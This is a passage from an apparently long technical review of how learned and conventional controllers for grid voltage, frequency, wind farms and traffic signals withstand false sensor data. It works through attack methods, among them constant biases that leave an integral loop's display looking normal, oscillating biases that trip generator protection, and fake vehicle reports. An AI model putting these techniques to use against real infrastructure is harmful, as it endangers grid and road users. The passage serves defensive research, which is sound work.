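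Shereen and colleagues instead attribute this resilience to the learned controllers behaving more randomly. PPO and A2C train a network to assign probabilities to a range of actions, and the controller draws one of them. The same reading can therefore lead to different reference voltages, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn what a falsified reading will do. The training curves are consistent with this, since attackers took longer to learn a damaging attack against the learned controllers and learned a weaker one.

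Some theory also supports the idea. If an attacker can swap high and low voltage readings, a controller that follows its reading is always wrong, and one that always lowers the voltage is right only when the voltage is high. A controller that flips a coin is right half the time in both states, which no fixed rule can achieve. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, in some problems with falsified readings, no deterministic policy can match a particular random policy in every state.

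But the coin-flipping controller is right only half the time even when nobody is attacking. The theorem shows that randomness can help in some problems, but not that the randomness left over from PPO training does.

A controller that is hard to train an attack against is also not necessarily hard to harm. An attack trained on the MPC and used on PPO caused a deviation of 0.066 p.u., compared with 0.048 from the attack trained on PPO, so the figure in the table understates the deviation an attacker could cause. Even so, 0.066 is only half the deviation recorded for MPC-R.

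The attackers may have struggled against PPO because they had a much weaker signal to learn from, rather than because of randomness. An attacker earns far more per step once it pushes the voltage more than 0.2 p.u. from nominal, where the generators' reward drops sharply. Attackers probably crossed that threshold often enough to learn from it when training against the MPC, where deviations averaged 0.166 p.u., but they may seldom have crossed it against PPO.

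*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) suggests another way randomness could help. The researchers trained PPO policies on simulated chaotic systems, ten at each of five settings for how strongly training encourages random actions. Policies trained with this encouragement lost less performance when the researchers added noise to their readings. They link this to properties of the trained network, including the size of its weights, which limits how sharply its output can change when its inputs do. If they are right, the protection comes from a smoother network and would remain even if the operator always used the network's average action instead of drawing actions at random.

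Switching off the random draws in the microgrid's learned controllers and training a new attacker would help tell the explanations apart. If unpredictable actions protect the controllers, they should become much easier to harm. If the controllers are resilient only because their networks are smoother, the change should make little difference. Shereen and colleagues do not report such a test, and Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues used plain noise with no attacker.

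#### Other learned controllers

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on groups of learned controllers for robot hands, drones, traffic signals and grid voltage. The disturbances included random noise on the readings, falsifications calculated from the network's gradients, and attacks trained by reinforcement learning. They measured how well the controllers performed during a disturbance and how well they recovered once it stopped.

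Controllers trained with two PPO-type algorithms were more robust to disturbed readings than controllers trained with MADDPG, a multi-agent version of DDPG. This fits the randomness explanation, because MADDPG trains networks that always give the same action for the same readings. However, the algorithms differ in many other ways, and MADDPG's controllers were more robust when the disturbance affected the actions rather than the readings.

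Li and colleagues also found that robustness to one disturbance does not carry over to others. A group of controllers that withstands noise in every member's actions may fail when only one member's readings are noisy. Training settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of the 18 tasks, and better settings alone improved robustness by an average of 35%.

That makes it risky to attribute the microgrid result to PPO, let alone to learned control in general. Shereen and colleagues used their software library's default settings for PPO and A2C, and took the hand-built controller's settings from previously published code. Different settings for either kind of controller could have widened or narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues did not test any hand-built controllers, so their experiments do not show which kind is more resilient.

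### Learned tuning of hand-built controllers

A neural network can adjust a conventional controller instead of running the plant directly. Garcés and colleagues tested two such designs. In RL-PID, a learned policy changes the three gains of a PID loop at every step. In RL-MPC, it changes two weights in the MPC's optimisation, one for following the target closely and one for avoiding abrupt moves. Both designs keep the settings within fixed limits, so even a badly misled policy can choose only settings the engineer has allowed.

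The test plant was simple, with one input, one output and a response speed that varied. Even before any attack, its communication link had noise, lost packets and random delays, and its sensor drifted slowly. The attacks added a growing bias or amplified noise to the readings, or froze them at the last value.

RL-PID and RL-MPC had the lowest average error and the least variation of the controllers compared. RL-MPC gave the smoothest response, while RL-PID reacted more sharply around the attacks but took far less time to train. The most resilient controllers were rewarded for reducing a combination of present and accumulated error. Rewarding only a reduction in present error led to quick convergence but less resilience.

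It is hard to say how much of this comes from learning. The methods section lists adaptive control, MPC and PID as the benchmark controllers, but the results discussion compares the hybrids with adaptive control and a Koopman controller (one that uses a linear model fitted to data). The most informative comparison would be with the same PID loop with fixed gains and the same MPC with fixed weights. An MPC with a permanently high weight on smooth moves, for instance, would also respond less to noisy readings. Garcés and colleagues present their comparison only in charts, without the underlying numbers.

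The growing bias is particularly hard for RL-PID to handle. Changing the gains affects how quickly the loop follows a drifting sensor, but the loop will still follow it as long as the integral gain is above zero. RL-PID's advantage is therefore probably in handling noise and frozen readings.

One of the study's measures of recovery is also misleading. It compares the average squared error after the attack with the average squared error before it:

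score = 1 − (error after / error before),

with negative values set to zero. A controller that recovers perfectly, with the same error after the attack as before, scores 0. To score close to 1, a controller must do far better after the attack than it did before, so the measure favours controllers that were performing badly to begin with.

The most important limit on this result is that none of the attacks was optimised. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning-based proportional-integral-derivative controllers*, used an optimised attack on a similar design, an RL-based PID controller for grid frequency. Their attacker had no access to the network's weights and had to work out harmful falsifications from how the controller responded. They concluded that the controller was inherently vulnerable, so keeping a hand-built loop underneath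 the network evidently does not remove the network's weaknesses. They then used adversarial training to strengthen the controller.

### Frequency controllers trained to withstand attacks

Several groups have designed learned controllers to cope with false data, mostly for controlling grid frequency. Frequency control keeps generation equal to demand across areas that exchange power over tie-lines. Dimitropoulos, Syrmakesis and Hatziargyriou (*DRL²FC*, 2024) trained a neural network to do this on a simulated grid under attack. They gave it no separate program for detecting or estimating attacks, so any resilience comes from the learned controller itself.

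They compared the learned controller with a tuned PID controller, an MPC, and a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which applies fixed gains calculated from a model of the plant, on a grid with two areas. In the one test they plot, demand in the first area rose by 0.01 p.u., and then the attacker added 0.01 p.u. to the second area's frequency reading. The learned controller handled the change in demand about as well as the others, but only it brought the frequency back to nominal under the attack.

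A short calculation shows why a conventional controller would fail here. Each area's controller normally tries to bring one combined error to zero, which Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026), in *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, write as

error = tie-line power deviation + β × frequency deviation,

where β is a constant. Take two identical areas with a true frequency deviation f, and let T be the tie-line deviation in the first area, so that it is −T in the second. If the second area's frequency reading is too high by b, controllers with an integral term settle where

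T + βf = 0 and −T + β(f + b) = 0.

Adding the two equations gives f = −b/2. On a 50 Hz grid, a false offset b of 0.01 p.u. is 0.5 Hz, so the frequency would settle 0.25 Hz too low.

The learned controller receives frequency and tie-line power as separate inputs, so in principle it can learn which combinations of the two occur only under attack. A controller that acts on their sum lacks that information. Randomness probably doesn't explain the learned controller's resilience, because the network scores each available command and a controller of this type normally takes the highest-scoring one after training.

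This is a real advantage for a controller trained under attack, but the comparison does not show that learning was necessary. Dimitropoulos and colleagues trained their controller for these conditions, while the hand-built controllers were standard designs with no protection against false data. Two of the three researchers had already worked on a hand-built frequency controller that estimates the attack. The new study took its grid parameters from that work but did not test that controller, which would have been the fairest comparison.

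The evidence is also thin. The study has three test scenarios, one of which falsifies a control command instead of a sensor reading, and it gives no table of results. It does not report whether the test attacks differed from those used in training. None of the attacks was optimised to exploit the learned controller, so the controller could have weak points that the tests missed.

Learned frequency controllers that have not trained under attack can perform badly when their readings are falsified. Dini and colleagues used MADDPG to train a controller for each of three areas of a simulated grid, then added small random changes to the first area's frequency and tie-line readings. Performance in that area deteriorated severely, and the disturbance spread to the other two. The disturbance continued for several seconds after the attack ended because one of the controller's inputs was an accumulated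 error. A learned controller with this kind of input can share the weakness of a hand-built controller with an integral term. Retraining with falsified readings made the controllers much steadier, but Dini and colleagues did not compare them with a hand-built one.

### Resilience from an added estimator

Many designs described as resilient learned controllers include a separate program that detects the attack or estimates the true readings. If that program replaces the false reading before the controller receives it, the controller itself may contribute little to the resilience.

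In *Cyberattack Aware Load Frequency Control in Power Systems*, Fahim, Atat and colleagues combined a reinforcement learning frequency controller with an attack detector and a neural network that predicts demand. When the detector raises an alarm, the system replaces the measured demand with the prediction. In a test on a model of the Spanish and Portuguese grid, the system kept the frequency steady during an attack that inflated the power readings, while a PID controller followed the false data. But the PID controller had neither the detector nor the predictions. An engineer could give a hand-built controller the same predictions, but Fahim and colleagues did not test that.

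The detector caught 96% of attacks on randomly chosen points of the grid and 92% of attacks on its most critical points, but its false-alarm rates averaged 10% and 14%, respectively. During each false alarm, the controller runs on predictions instead of sound measurements. How much this matters depends on how accurate the predictions are.

In *DAR-LFC* (Syrmakesis, Alcaraz and Hatziargyriou, 2024), all the resilience comes from a neural network that estimates the combined error signal the frequency controller uses. The system switches to this estimate when an attack corrupts the real signal. This does not require a learned controller, because the estimate could go to an ordinary PID loop.

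Other designs combine reinforcement learning with an estimator. *Load frequency control based on reinforcement learning for microgrids* (2025) describes a program that estimates the plant's true state and the attack together, then passes the estimated attack to a controller trained with DDPG. *Smart Frequency Control of Cyber-Physical Power System Under False Data Injection Attacks* describes a system with an estimator, a detector, an observer and a separate controller, and uses reinforcement learning only to choose that controller's settings. A good result from either system could come from the estimator, the learning or the combination, and a comparison with an unprotected controller cannot show which.

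*A Multi-layer Resilient Control Framework for Networked Microgrids* (2026) comes closest to separating them, because Huang, Cao and colleagues added the parts one at a time. They started with a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a PID controller without the derivative term, on a simulated network of four microgrids. They then made the microgrids send readings only when the error passed a threshold, added an observer to detect and estimate attacks, and finally added an RL policy that generates correcting signals.

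| System | Peak frequency deviation (Hz) | Average steady deviation (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| PI controller, regular readings | 0.0218 | 0.0153 |
| With threshold-based readings | 0.0165 | 0.0124 |
| With attack observer as well | 0.0148 | 0.0109 |
| With RL policy as well | 0.0121 | 0.0097 |

The full system cut the peak deviation by 44%. Over half of that improvement came from changing when the microgrids send readings, which involves neither learning nor an attack estimate. The RL policy contributed 28% of the improvement and the observer 18%. The policy contributed 21% of the improvement in the steady deviation.

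The learned part reduced the peak by more than the observer did. But it acts only after the observer has detected an attack, so it depends on the observer working. The order in which Huang and colleagues added the parts may also affect each part's share of the reduction, since the last part added has less error left to remove. They did not test the RL policy without the observer, or a hand-built correction in place of the policy. The stakes in this test were also low, because the frequency strayed by only about 0.02 Hz even with the unprotected PI controller.

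## The case that the sensor channel matters more than the controller

Several of the resilient designs above may work mainly because a program repairs the readings. More generally, a third view holds that an attacker who chooses the readings largely chooses the outcome, whether a neural network or a formula computes the action. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) reach this conclusion for traffic signals in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*. They misled a learned controller with false vehicle reports and attribute the weakness to the reporting channel, not the trained policy. Simple algebra supports the same view for control loops that hold a measured value at a target.

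### The cost of a constant bias

Let r be the target, y the true value and b a constant falsification, so that the controller receives y + b. An integral term I accumulates the error in the reading:

dI/dt = k × (r − (y + b)),

where k is the integral gain. If the loop settles, I has stopped changing, so r − (y + b) must be zero and

y = r − b.

The true value is off by exactly b, and this error doesn't depend on k, the controller's other gains, or the plant's properties. Boyd's Stanford lecture notes, *Integral action*, present the same property as a benefit, because the loop reaches its set point even if the engineer has badly misjudged how strongly the plant responds. The zero-error result is a standard homework problem, as in FBSwiki's *Exercise*.

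If the target voltage is 1.00 p.u. and the sensor reads 0.05 too high, the true voltage settles at 0.95, the bottom of the usual 5% band. A higher gain may get it there sooner but doesn't change where it settles. The sensor reading returns to 1.00, so the loop appears to be working perfectly on the operator's display. Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback*, prove that in one class of loops with integrators, the controller's monitored output also returns to normal.

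The result holds only if the loop is stable and the actuator has enough capacity to make the full correction. In the earlier inverter example, a bias of 0.03 would have taken the voltage to 0.970, but the inverter ran out of capacity at 0.980. An attacker can also do more damage than a constant bias does, as the trained attacker in the microgrid study did by varying the falsification over time.

*Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (Umsonst and Sandberg, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which integral action slowed down an attacker who was trying to stay hidden. The controller's design can therefore affect how quickly damage develops, even where it doesn't affect the final error.

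### Any controller with one sensor faces a similar limit

Suppose a street's voltage would be 1.00 + d without any correction, where d is a real disturbance, and the controller shifts it by u. Once everything has settled, the reading is

1.00 + d + u + b.

The controller can calculate at most the sum of the real change d and the false change b from the readings and its own output u. A real rise of 0.05 and a false rise of 0.05 therefore produce the same readings and the same response. If the controller fully cancels a real rise, it will lower a healthy voltage to 0.95 when the rise is false. If it cancels only half, it will leave the street at 1.025 after a real rise and lower a healthy voltage to 0.975 after a false one.

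A controller that removes a given share of a real disturbance passes on the same share of a false one. The droop curve in the earlier example passes on only 29% of a constant bias, but it also leaves 71% of every real disturbance uncorrected.

This argument does not depend on the controller's design, so it applies equally to a neural network that reads only the local voltage. The full floor of b also applies to some learned policies, including Dini and colleagues' frequency controllers, whose accumulated-error input stops changing only when the measured error is zero. It also applies to RL-PID, for the reason given earlier, and to a policy that only chooses set points for a conventional PI loop.

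In the microgrid study, a constant bias of 0.1 p.u. would have moved the voltage by about 0.1 p.u. if the learned controllers had fully corrected lasting voltage deviations using voltage alone. The worst attack reported against PPO moved it by 0.066 p.u. Unless the attackers missed this simple attack, the PPO networks either left at least a third of a lasting deviation uncorrected or used other information. They also read frequency, but the attackers were falsifying that too.

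A learned policy could overcome the limit if it had another way to tell d from b. With memory, it might learn that real voltages seldom jump by 0.05 in one step and discount readings that do. But an attacker can introduce the bias gradually, as in the bias attack that *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) models. Readings from other sensors are a better way to tell the two apart.

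### How far cross-checking can go

With three voltmeters on the same point, one false reading stands out because the other two agree. If two voltmeters give matching false readings, the accurate one looks faulty. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend this to any plant described by a known linear model. They assume the attacker controls a fixed set of at most q sensors and can report any values from them. No program can then always recover the plant's true state unless every pair of different states would produce different unfalsified readings at more than 2q sensors.

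The proof supposes that only 2q sensors distinguish state A from state B. When the plant is in A, the attacker makes q of them report the values they would report in B. When the plant is in B, the attacker makes the other q report the values they would report in A. The readings are identical in both cases, so no program can tell the states apart.

A defender can therefore guarantee recovery only when the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors, and the limit is often lower. A feeder may have a hundred voltmeters, but if only two respond to a problem at the end of one street, a single false reading there creates a tie.

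The limit applies to the worst case. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes two methods that can, under certain conditions, recover the state even when more than half of the sensors are under attack. Fawzi and colleagues also note that prior knowledge of which states are possible, or a cap on the size of the falsifications, would change the problem. Most experiments in this field involve both, so a policy that has learned what normal operation looks like might do better than the limit suggests.

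A second result in the same paper comes close to proving the third view for linear plants. If any controller can stabilise the plant despite the falsified sensors, the same readings contain enough information to recover the true state. An engineer can therefore put a resilient estimator in front of an ordinary state-feedback controller without changing the controller. A neural network might learn to estimate the state, which would be useful where nobody has a good model of the plant, but it cannot extract information that the readings do not contain.

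The controller still has some influence. Fawzi and colleagues show that feedback can change the plant's behavior so that any difference between two states appears in more sensors' readings, which raises the number of falsified sensors the system can tolerate.

Grid operators already correct for unintentional sensor errors. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, includes a correction for meter error in its glossary definition of area control error (NERC, 2009), the quantity that generation control is designed to bring to zero. This correction works when the operator knows the size of the meter's error. An attacker's b is an error of the same form, but the operator does not know its size.

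### Attacks on hand-built controllers

Automatic generation control is an integral loop, so it should not correct a constant bias in its sensor data. Shereen and colleagues attacked it on a simulated 60 Hz grid with three areas, for 200 seconds at a time. They limited the falsification to 300 MW for tie-line power flows and 0.36 Hz for frequency. When the attacker could falsify only the flow readings, attacks not designed to avoid detection moved the target area's frequency by up to about 0.5 Hz, and attacks trained to avoid detection moved it by slightly over 0.4 Hz. When the attacker could also falsify frequency readings, the deviation reached 0.6 Hz, which is beyond the security limit for many applications.

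A constant offset of 0.36 Hz in every area's frequency reading would by itself leave the grid 0.36 Hz from nominal, which accounts for much of the 0.6 Hz. The rest presumably comes from varying the falsification over time and from ordinary changes in load.

The flow readings behave differently because of a built-in cross-check. What one area exports, the others import, so the honest flow deviations add up to zero, and the attacker has to keep the false ones adding up to roughly zero as well. Write Tᵢ for an area's true flow deviation, aᵢ for the falsification and f for the shared frequency deviation. When the loops settle,

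Tᵢ + aᵢ + βᵢf = 0

in every area. Adding the three equations removes the T and a terms and leaves f = 0. A constant falsification of the flows therefore makes the areas exchange the wrong amount of power but does not shift the frequency. To do that, the attacker has to keep changing the false flows. Frequency readings lack this particular constraint, but Shereen and colleagues point out that an operator can verify them against neighbouring buses.

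In a microgrid, false frequency readings can disconnect a generator within seconds. Mohamed and Kundur (2023), in *On the Use of Reinforcement Learning for Attacking and Defending Load Frequency*, modelled a 2.5 MVA microgrid in rural Ontario and two variants of it. They trained an RL attacker that had no prior knowledge of the plant and could observe only the frequency and its rate of change. The attacker quickly found that a simple bias would trip the generator's over- or under-frequency protection, and it kept favouring this attack until Mohamed and Kundur added a penalty for it.

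The attacker then learned to make the bias oscillate in time with the generator's natural swings. In detailed simulations, the bias ranged from −3.5 to +2 Hz, and the true frequency began changing faster than 3 Hz per second, the threshold at which a protective relay disconnects the generator.

That budget is up to ten times the one in the generation-control study. The controller's settings may also have mattered. The two variants in these simulations had secondary control gains of 10 and 12, compared with 3 in the base model. The gain doesn't affect where the loop settles under a constant bias, but it does affect how strongly the loop amplifies an oscillation. The third view is therefore weaker for attacks that vary over time.

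A controller that plans ahead is not necessarily less vulnerable to falsified sensor data. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Penetration Testing of a Microgrid Control Algorithm*, Neal, Dagdougui and colleagues (2020) built a model predictive controller (MPC) for a small microgrid with a solar panel, a battery and three households. Every hour, the controller planned the next 24 hours of battery use to minimise the electricity bill, using perfect forecasts of demand, sunshine and prices. The attacker could falsify only the battery's reported charge.

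When the attacker had to keep the reported battery charge within 5% of the true charge, the bill over two days rose by 9–36%, depending on how full the battery was at the start. When the attacker could report any level between the permitted minimum of 75% and full, the bill rose by 14–348%. The 348% increase was from a small starting bill, which rose from $1.06 to $4.75.

The trained attacker mostly reported a charge close to the permitted minimum of 75%. Because little appeared to be available, the controller saved the charge and bought power from the grid. The controller had ordered every charge and discharge itself, so here too it could have exposed the false readings, by keeping a running tally of energy in and out. Instead, it started each hour's plan from the reported charge.

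### Attacks that leave the readings alone

Two attacks on hand-built inverter controls do not falsify sensor readings, although people also cite them as evidence for this view. *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which researchers at NREL carried out on droop frequency control in a 10-bus model of the New England grid. Each inverter's output in the model is a coefficient k times the local frequency deviation. The attacker could change one inverter's coefficient at a time to −1, 0 or 1, every hundredth of a second for five seconds.

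Changing a linear rule's coefficient has the same effect as scaling its sensor reading. An inverter with coefficient k′ instead of k behaves exactly as if its sensor reported k′/k times the true deviation. A negative coefficient is equivalent to a sensor that reports high frequency as low, which makes the inverter worsen every disturbance. The result is therefore relevant to false data, provided the attacker's budget allows a falsification that large.

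The harm is hard to interpret, however, because Prasad and colleagues measured it as a total score for extra frequency deviation across all buses and time steps, with no physical limit for comparison. The best attack that never changed its target scored 584. Three trained attackers scored 584, 590 and 1,085, but the highest scorer partly exploited numerical errors in the simulation, so its score probably overstates the danger to a real grid.

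The second attack used a grid's own voltage-control scheme against it. *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (Veith, Wenninghoff et al., 2022) simulated a standard medium-voltage network in which inverters at six buses regulate voltage by a fixed rule. At each step, an inverter changes its reactive power in proportion to the voltage error, so the rule accumulates error like an integral term. The attacker controlled the inverters at three other buses and could use their full reactive capacity.

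The malicious inverters alternated between full injection and full absorption. The other inverters measured the voltage accurately and followed their rule, but responded so late that they added to the next swing. In simulations with July weather, voltage rose above 1.25 p.u., a deviation more than five times the usual 5% tolerance, and after two or three swings the simulator could no longer find a solution.

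Veith and colleagues made the attack easier than it would be in practice. They gave each solar plant a capacity of 50 MVA so that the effect would appear quickly, and they left out the grid rules under which an operator would disconnect the attacker after the first swing.

Veith and colleagues regard predictability as the main weakness of fixed rules, and some utilities publish their inverter settings. But keeping the rule secret might not help much. When Veith and colleagues gave control of the malicious inverters to an RL agent that knew neither the rule nor the network, the agent rediscovered the attack and alternated even faster.

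They conclude that defenders need controllers that adapt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation*, described earlier, took this approach. So did *Adam-based Augmented Random Search for Control Policies* (2022), which trains an agent to adjust the curves of uncompromised inverters to damp the oscillations that compromised ones cause. This counts against the third view, at least for this kind of attack, because the readings are accurate. Securing the sensors would achieve nothing, and the remaining defence is to change how the controllers respond.

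### False queues at a traffic signal

The traffic study tests the third view more directly, because it holds the controller fixed and varies how much the attacker knows about it. Saleh and colleagues simulated a real four-way junction in Cologne, where a controller trained with PPO chose one of eight signal phases every ten seconds. It based each choice on the queue length and the longest-waiting vehicle's delay in each of eight lanes, which vehicles reported by radio.

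The attacker was on one approach road and could only add non-existent vehicles to the queues in that road's two lanes. Saleh and colleagues compared several ways to choose how many to add. In the simplest, the attacker always reported the largest queue the budget allowed, which requires no knowledge of the controller. In a more elaborate method, the attacker watched the signals, trained a substitute network to imitate the controller, and used it to calculate the false reports. The table shows the average wait across the junction.

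| Attack | Up to 10 false vehicles per lane (s) | Up to 20 (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random false queues | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Substitute trained on the attacker's own road | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Substitute trained on all four roads | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Largest allowed queue at every step | 17.5 | 28.4 |

The attacker who knew nothing did at least as much damage as those who had trained a substitute network. Full access to the controller's weights hardly helped. In a separate comparison with ten false vehicles per lane, an attacker who used the real network's gradients but could add vehicles on only one road caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 seconds using the substitute.

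An attacker can easily tell how to falsify the data. A longer reported queue earns more green time, so the attacker only has to report as many vehicles as possible. With ten false vehicles per lane, the attacker's road went from 46% of the green time to 66%. The average wait on that road fell slightly, from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the average wait on the other three roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. Random false queues had less effect because they used only part of the budget of false vehicles in most steps.

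With 20% less traffic, adding 20 false vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds. With 20% more traffic, it raised the wait from 8.3 to 26.3 seconds. A different attack intervened only when the controller's decision looked close, about 4% of steps, and had no effect on the average wait.

#### Did a conventional controller face the same reports?

The study tested no conventional signal controller under attack. It included a fixed-time controller, which runs through its phases on a set schedule, as a baseline. That controller's average wait was 38.9 seconds, and false vehicle reports would not have changed this because it ignores vehicle reports. The learned controller is therefore clearly the more vulnerable of the two in terms of added delay, but even with 20 false vehicles per lane, its average wait was about ten seconds shorter than the fixed-time controller's.

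A comparison with a hand-built controller that responds to queues would be more informative. A rule that gives the green light to the longest queue would probably fail in the same way. With ten false vehicles in each of the attacker's lanes, a real queue elsewhere would have to grow ten vehicles longer than it would without the attack to get a green light. Saleh and colleagues list an earlier falsified-data attack on I-SIG, a signal controller that does not use RL, but did not attack it themselves.

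#### Where the controller still matters

Some of Saleh and colleagues' own results suggest that the policy matters even under realistic attacks. They trained five more controllers with the same method but different random seeds, then attacked each one using a substitute and ten false vehicles per lane. Average waits rose from about 5.4 seconds to between 10.0 and 13.3, compared with 15.4 for the controller in the main experiment. The channel and the budget were the same throughout, but the attack added roughly twice as much delay with the most vulnerable controller as with the least. Waits increased with every controller, which supports the researchers' conclusion that the channel is dangerous, but the size of the increase depended partly on the controller.

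The gap is much larger once the attacker can ignore what is physically feasible. An attacker who had access to the network's gradients and could raise or lower every reading on all four roads increased the average wait to about 56 seconds. That is more than three times the damage from any realistic attack with the same budget per lane, and a longer wait than under the fixed-time signal. The third view explains this result less well, because the attacker chose the falsifications to exploit this particular network, and a different controller might have responded quite differently.

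The 56-second attack, however, added both knowledge of the network and control of every reading, and the extra control alone could do a lot of damage. An attacker who knew nothing about the network could, for example, report long queues on the emptiest road and short ones everywhere else. Saleh and colleagues did not test a simple rule with that much control, so it is unclear how much of the extra delay comes from weaknesses in the network and how much from the ability to falsify more readings.

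## Why the direct comparisons disagree

Chen and colleagues found a hand-built controller far more robust than two learned ones, and Shereen and colleagues found the opposite. Two newer studies have mixed results. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) covers the steering of two simulated wind turbines, and *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers traffic signals on simulated road networks in Jinan and Hangzhou. The table also includes the frequency-control test by Dimitropoulos and colleagues.

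| Study | Plant | Hand-built rival | Budget | Attack method | Limits on actions | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Voltage, 6 and 39 buses | MPC | 5% | Queries to the controller at each step | Grid limits built into the MPC only | MPC |
| Shereen and colleagues | Microgrid voltage | Feedback formula (called MPC) | 0.1 p.u., 0.6 Hz | RL attackers trained on each controller | None stated | Learned |
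| Dimitropoulos and colleagues | Frequency, two areas | PID, MPC, LQR | 0.01 p.u. | One fixed bias for all | Learned controller picks from a list | Learned |
| Quick and colleagues | Two wind turbines | Optimiser with a wake model | 4 m/s wind speed, 10° direction, others | RL attackers trained on learned controllers only | Optimiser cannot do worse than no steering | Depends on the learned controller's training |
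| Li, Liu and colleagues | Traffic signals, 12 or 16 junctions | Max-pressure rule, fixed timing | Noise of 3.5 or 4 per reading, or 25–50% of sensors lost | Random for all, tailored for learned only | All choose among set phases | Depends on the type of corruption |

Standard benchmarks such as *RoAd-RL* (2026) and *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) do not settle the question because they are designed to test reinforcement learning policies. A good score on either shows how a policy compares with other policies, not with a rule-based controller such as a droop curve or a PI loop.

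### Attack strength

A controller can look robust because the attacker's search failed. Shereen and colleagues provide an unusually good check on this because they ran every trained attack on every controller. The table gives the largest voltage deviation in p.u.

| Attack trained on | Used on MPC | Used on MPC-R | Used on A2C | Used on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.089 | 0.066 |
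| MPC-R | 0.169 | 0.133 | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| A2C | 0.144 | 0.114 | 0.068 | 0.056 |
| PPO | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.048 + 0.016 = 0.064 | 0.048 |

The last row shows that the attack trained on PPO did 0.016 p.u. more damage to A2C than to PPO. Of the four attacks, it was the weakest against PPO. An attacker who knew that the operator used PPO could have used the attack trained on the MPC instead, so training against PPO missed at least 27% of the damage available. Taking the worst figure in each column, the hand-built controllers deviated 1.5 to 2.6 times as far as the learned ones, rather than 2 to 3.5 times. The ranking doesn't change, since 0.066 is still far below 0.166. Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because the attackers were trained to reduce total reward over a run, while the table records the largest deviation.

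If Shereen and colleagues are right that PPO's randomness protected it, the randomness did so more by hindering the attacker's training than by weakening the finished attack. Researchers studying image classifiers had met the same problem years earlier. Some defences altered each image at random before classifying it, which kept changing the gradient, so standard attacks failed even though the defences were still vulnerable. Attackers then broke them by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

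Researchers in that field now expect a defence to be tested against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with the defence in mind. Saleh and colleagues ask for the same in traffic control. In the microgrid, an adaptive attacker could train an attack against a copy of PPO that always takes its average action, then use that attack on the original.

A failed search can also make a hand-built controller look less vulnerable than it is. The search that Chen and colleagues published starts from the true readings, nudges each one slightly up and slightly down, and compares how far the controller's action moves in the two cases. The attacker uses the difference to decide which way to push the reading. But an MPC with a linear model, like theirs, usually responds in proportion to small changes, or not at all if it is at a limit. The two movements are then equal, and the search finds no direction.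 It does find one for a neural network, because the network's response is curved and the two movements differ.

On the 6-bus grid, the optimised attack did barely more damage to the MPC than random noise did. The controller may be robust, or the search for a damaging attack may have stalled. On the 39-bus grid, the optimised attack did clearly more damage than noise, so the search can't have stalled everywhere. Testing the MPC with the attacks tuned on PPO and A2C would help show how much the search missed.

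The attackers in the two studies also had different aims. Chen and colleagues' attacker tried to change the action as much as possible at each step, whatever the consequences. Shereen and colleagues' attacker was rewarded for damage over the whole run, so it could learn to keep pushing in one direction. A sustained push matters most against a controller that accumulates error, because pushes in opposite directions largely cancel.

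Li, Liu and colleagues ran two tailored attacks on their learned traffic controllers, one to change the chosen action and one to lower the controller's estimate of future reward. In several tests, uniform noise did more damage. With noise of up to 3.5 per reading on one Hangzhou dataset, the average journey under CoLight, a learned controller, took 971 seconds, compared with 752 and 507 under the tailored attacks. The tailored attacks could have chosen any false readings that the noise produced, so they fell well short of the worst case.

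The max-pressure rule, which favours traffic movements with long queues behind them and room ahead, was not tested against a tailored attack, and the wind-farm optimiser was tested only against attacks trained on other controllers. Yet attackers can tailor an attack to a hand-built controller. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (2020), the attacker trained a substitute for the signal controller I-SIG and used it to choose false vehicle data. One false vehicle trajectory per attack could cause significant damage.

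Researchers also cannot rely on one good method of searching for attacks. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), a new attack on learned controllers beat every random attack with the same access in only 12 of 15 settings.

### What each controller reads

In the microgrid, the hand-built MPC read its neighbours' voltages and the learned controllers did not. Leaving out the reactive-power terms and setting every weight to 1, the MPC changes a generator's reference voltage at a rate proportional to

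(v − v_ref) + (v − v₁) + (v − v₂),

where v is the generator's own reading and v₁ and v₂ are its neighbours'. Suppose all the true voltages are nominal. If the attacker raises the generator's own reading by ε and lowers both neighbours' readings by ε, the expression equals ε + 2ε + 2ε = 5ε. Without the neighbours' readings it would be ε, so reading them lets the attacker push the voltage five times as fast.

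They do not change the final error under a constant attack, because each true voltage still settles off target by the amount its own sensor is falsified. But secondary control ran for only one second in each simulation, so speed mattered. This fits the modest drop from 0.166 to 0.133 when the controller stopped reading its neighbours. MPC-R is therefore the closest match for PPO's inputs, and it still deviated twice as far as PPO when each faced its own worst attack.

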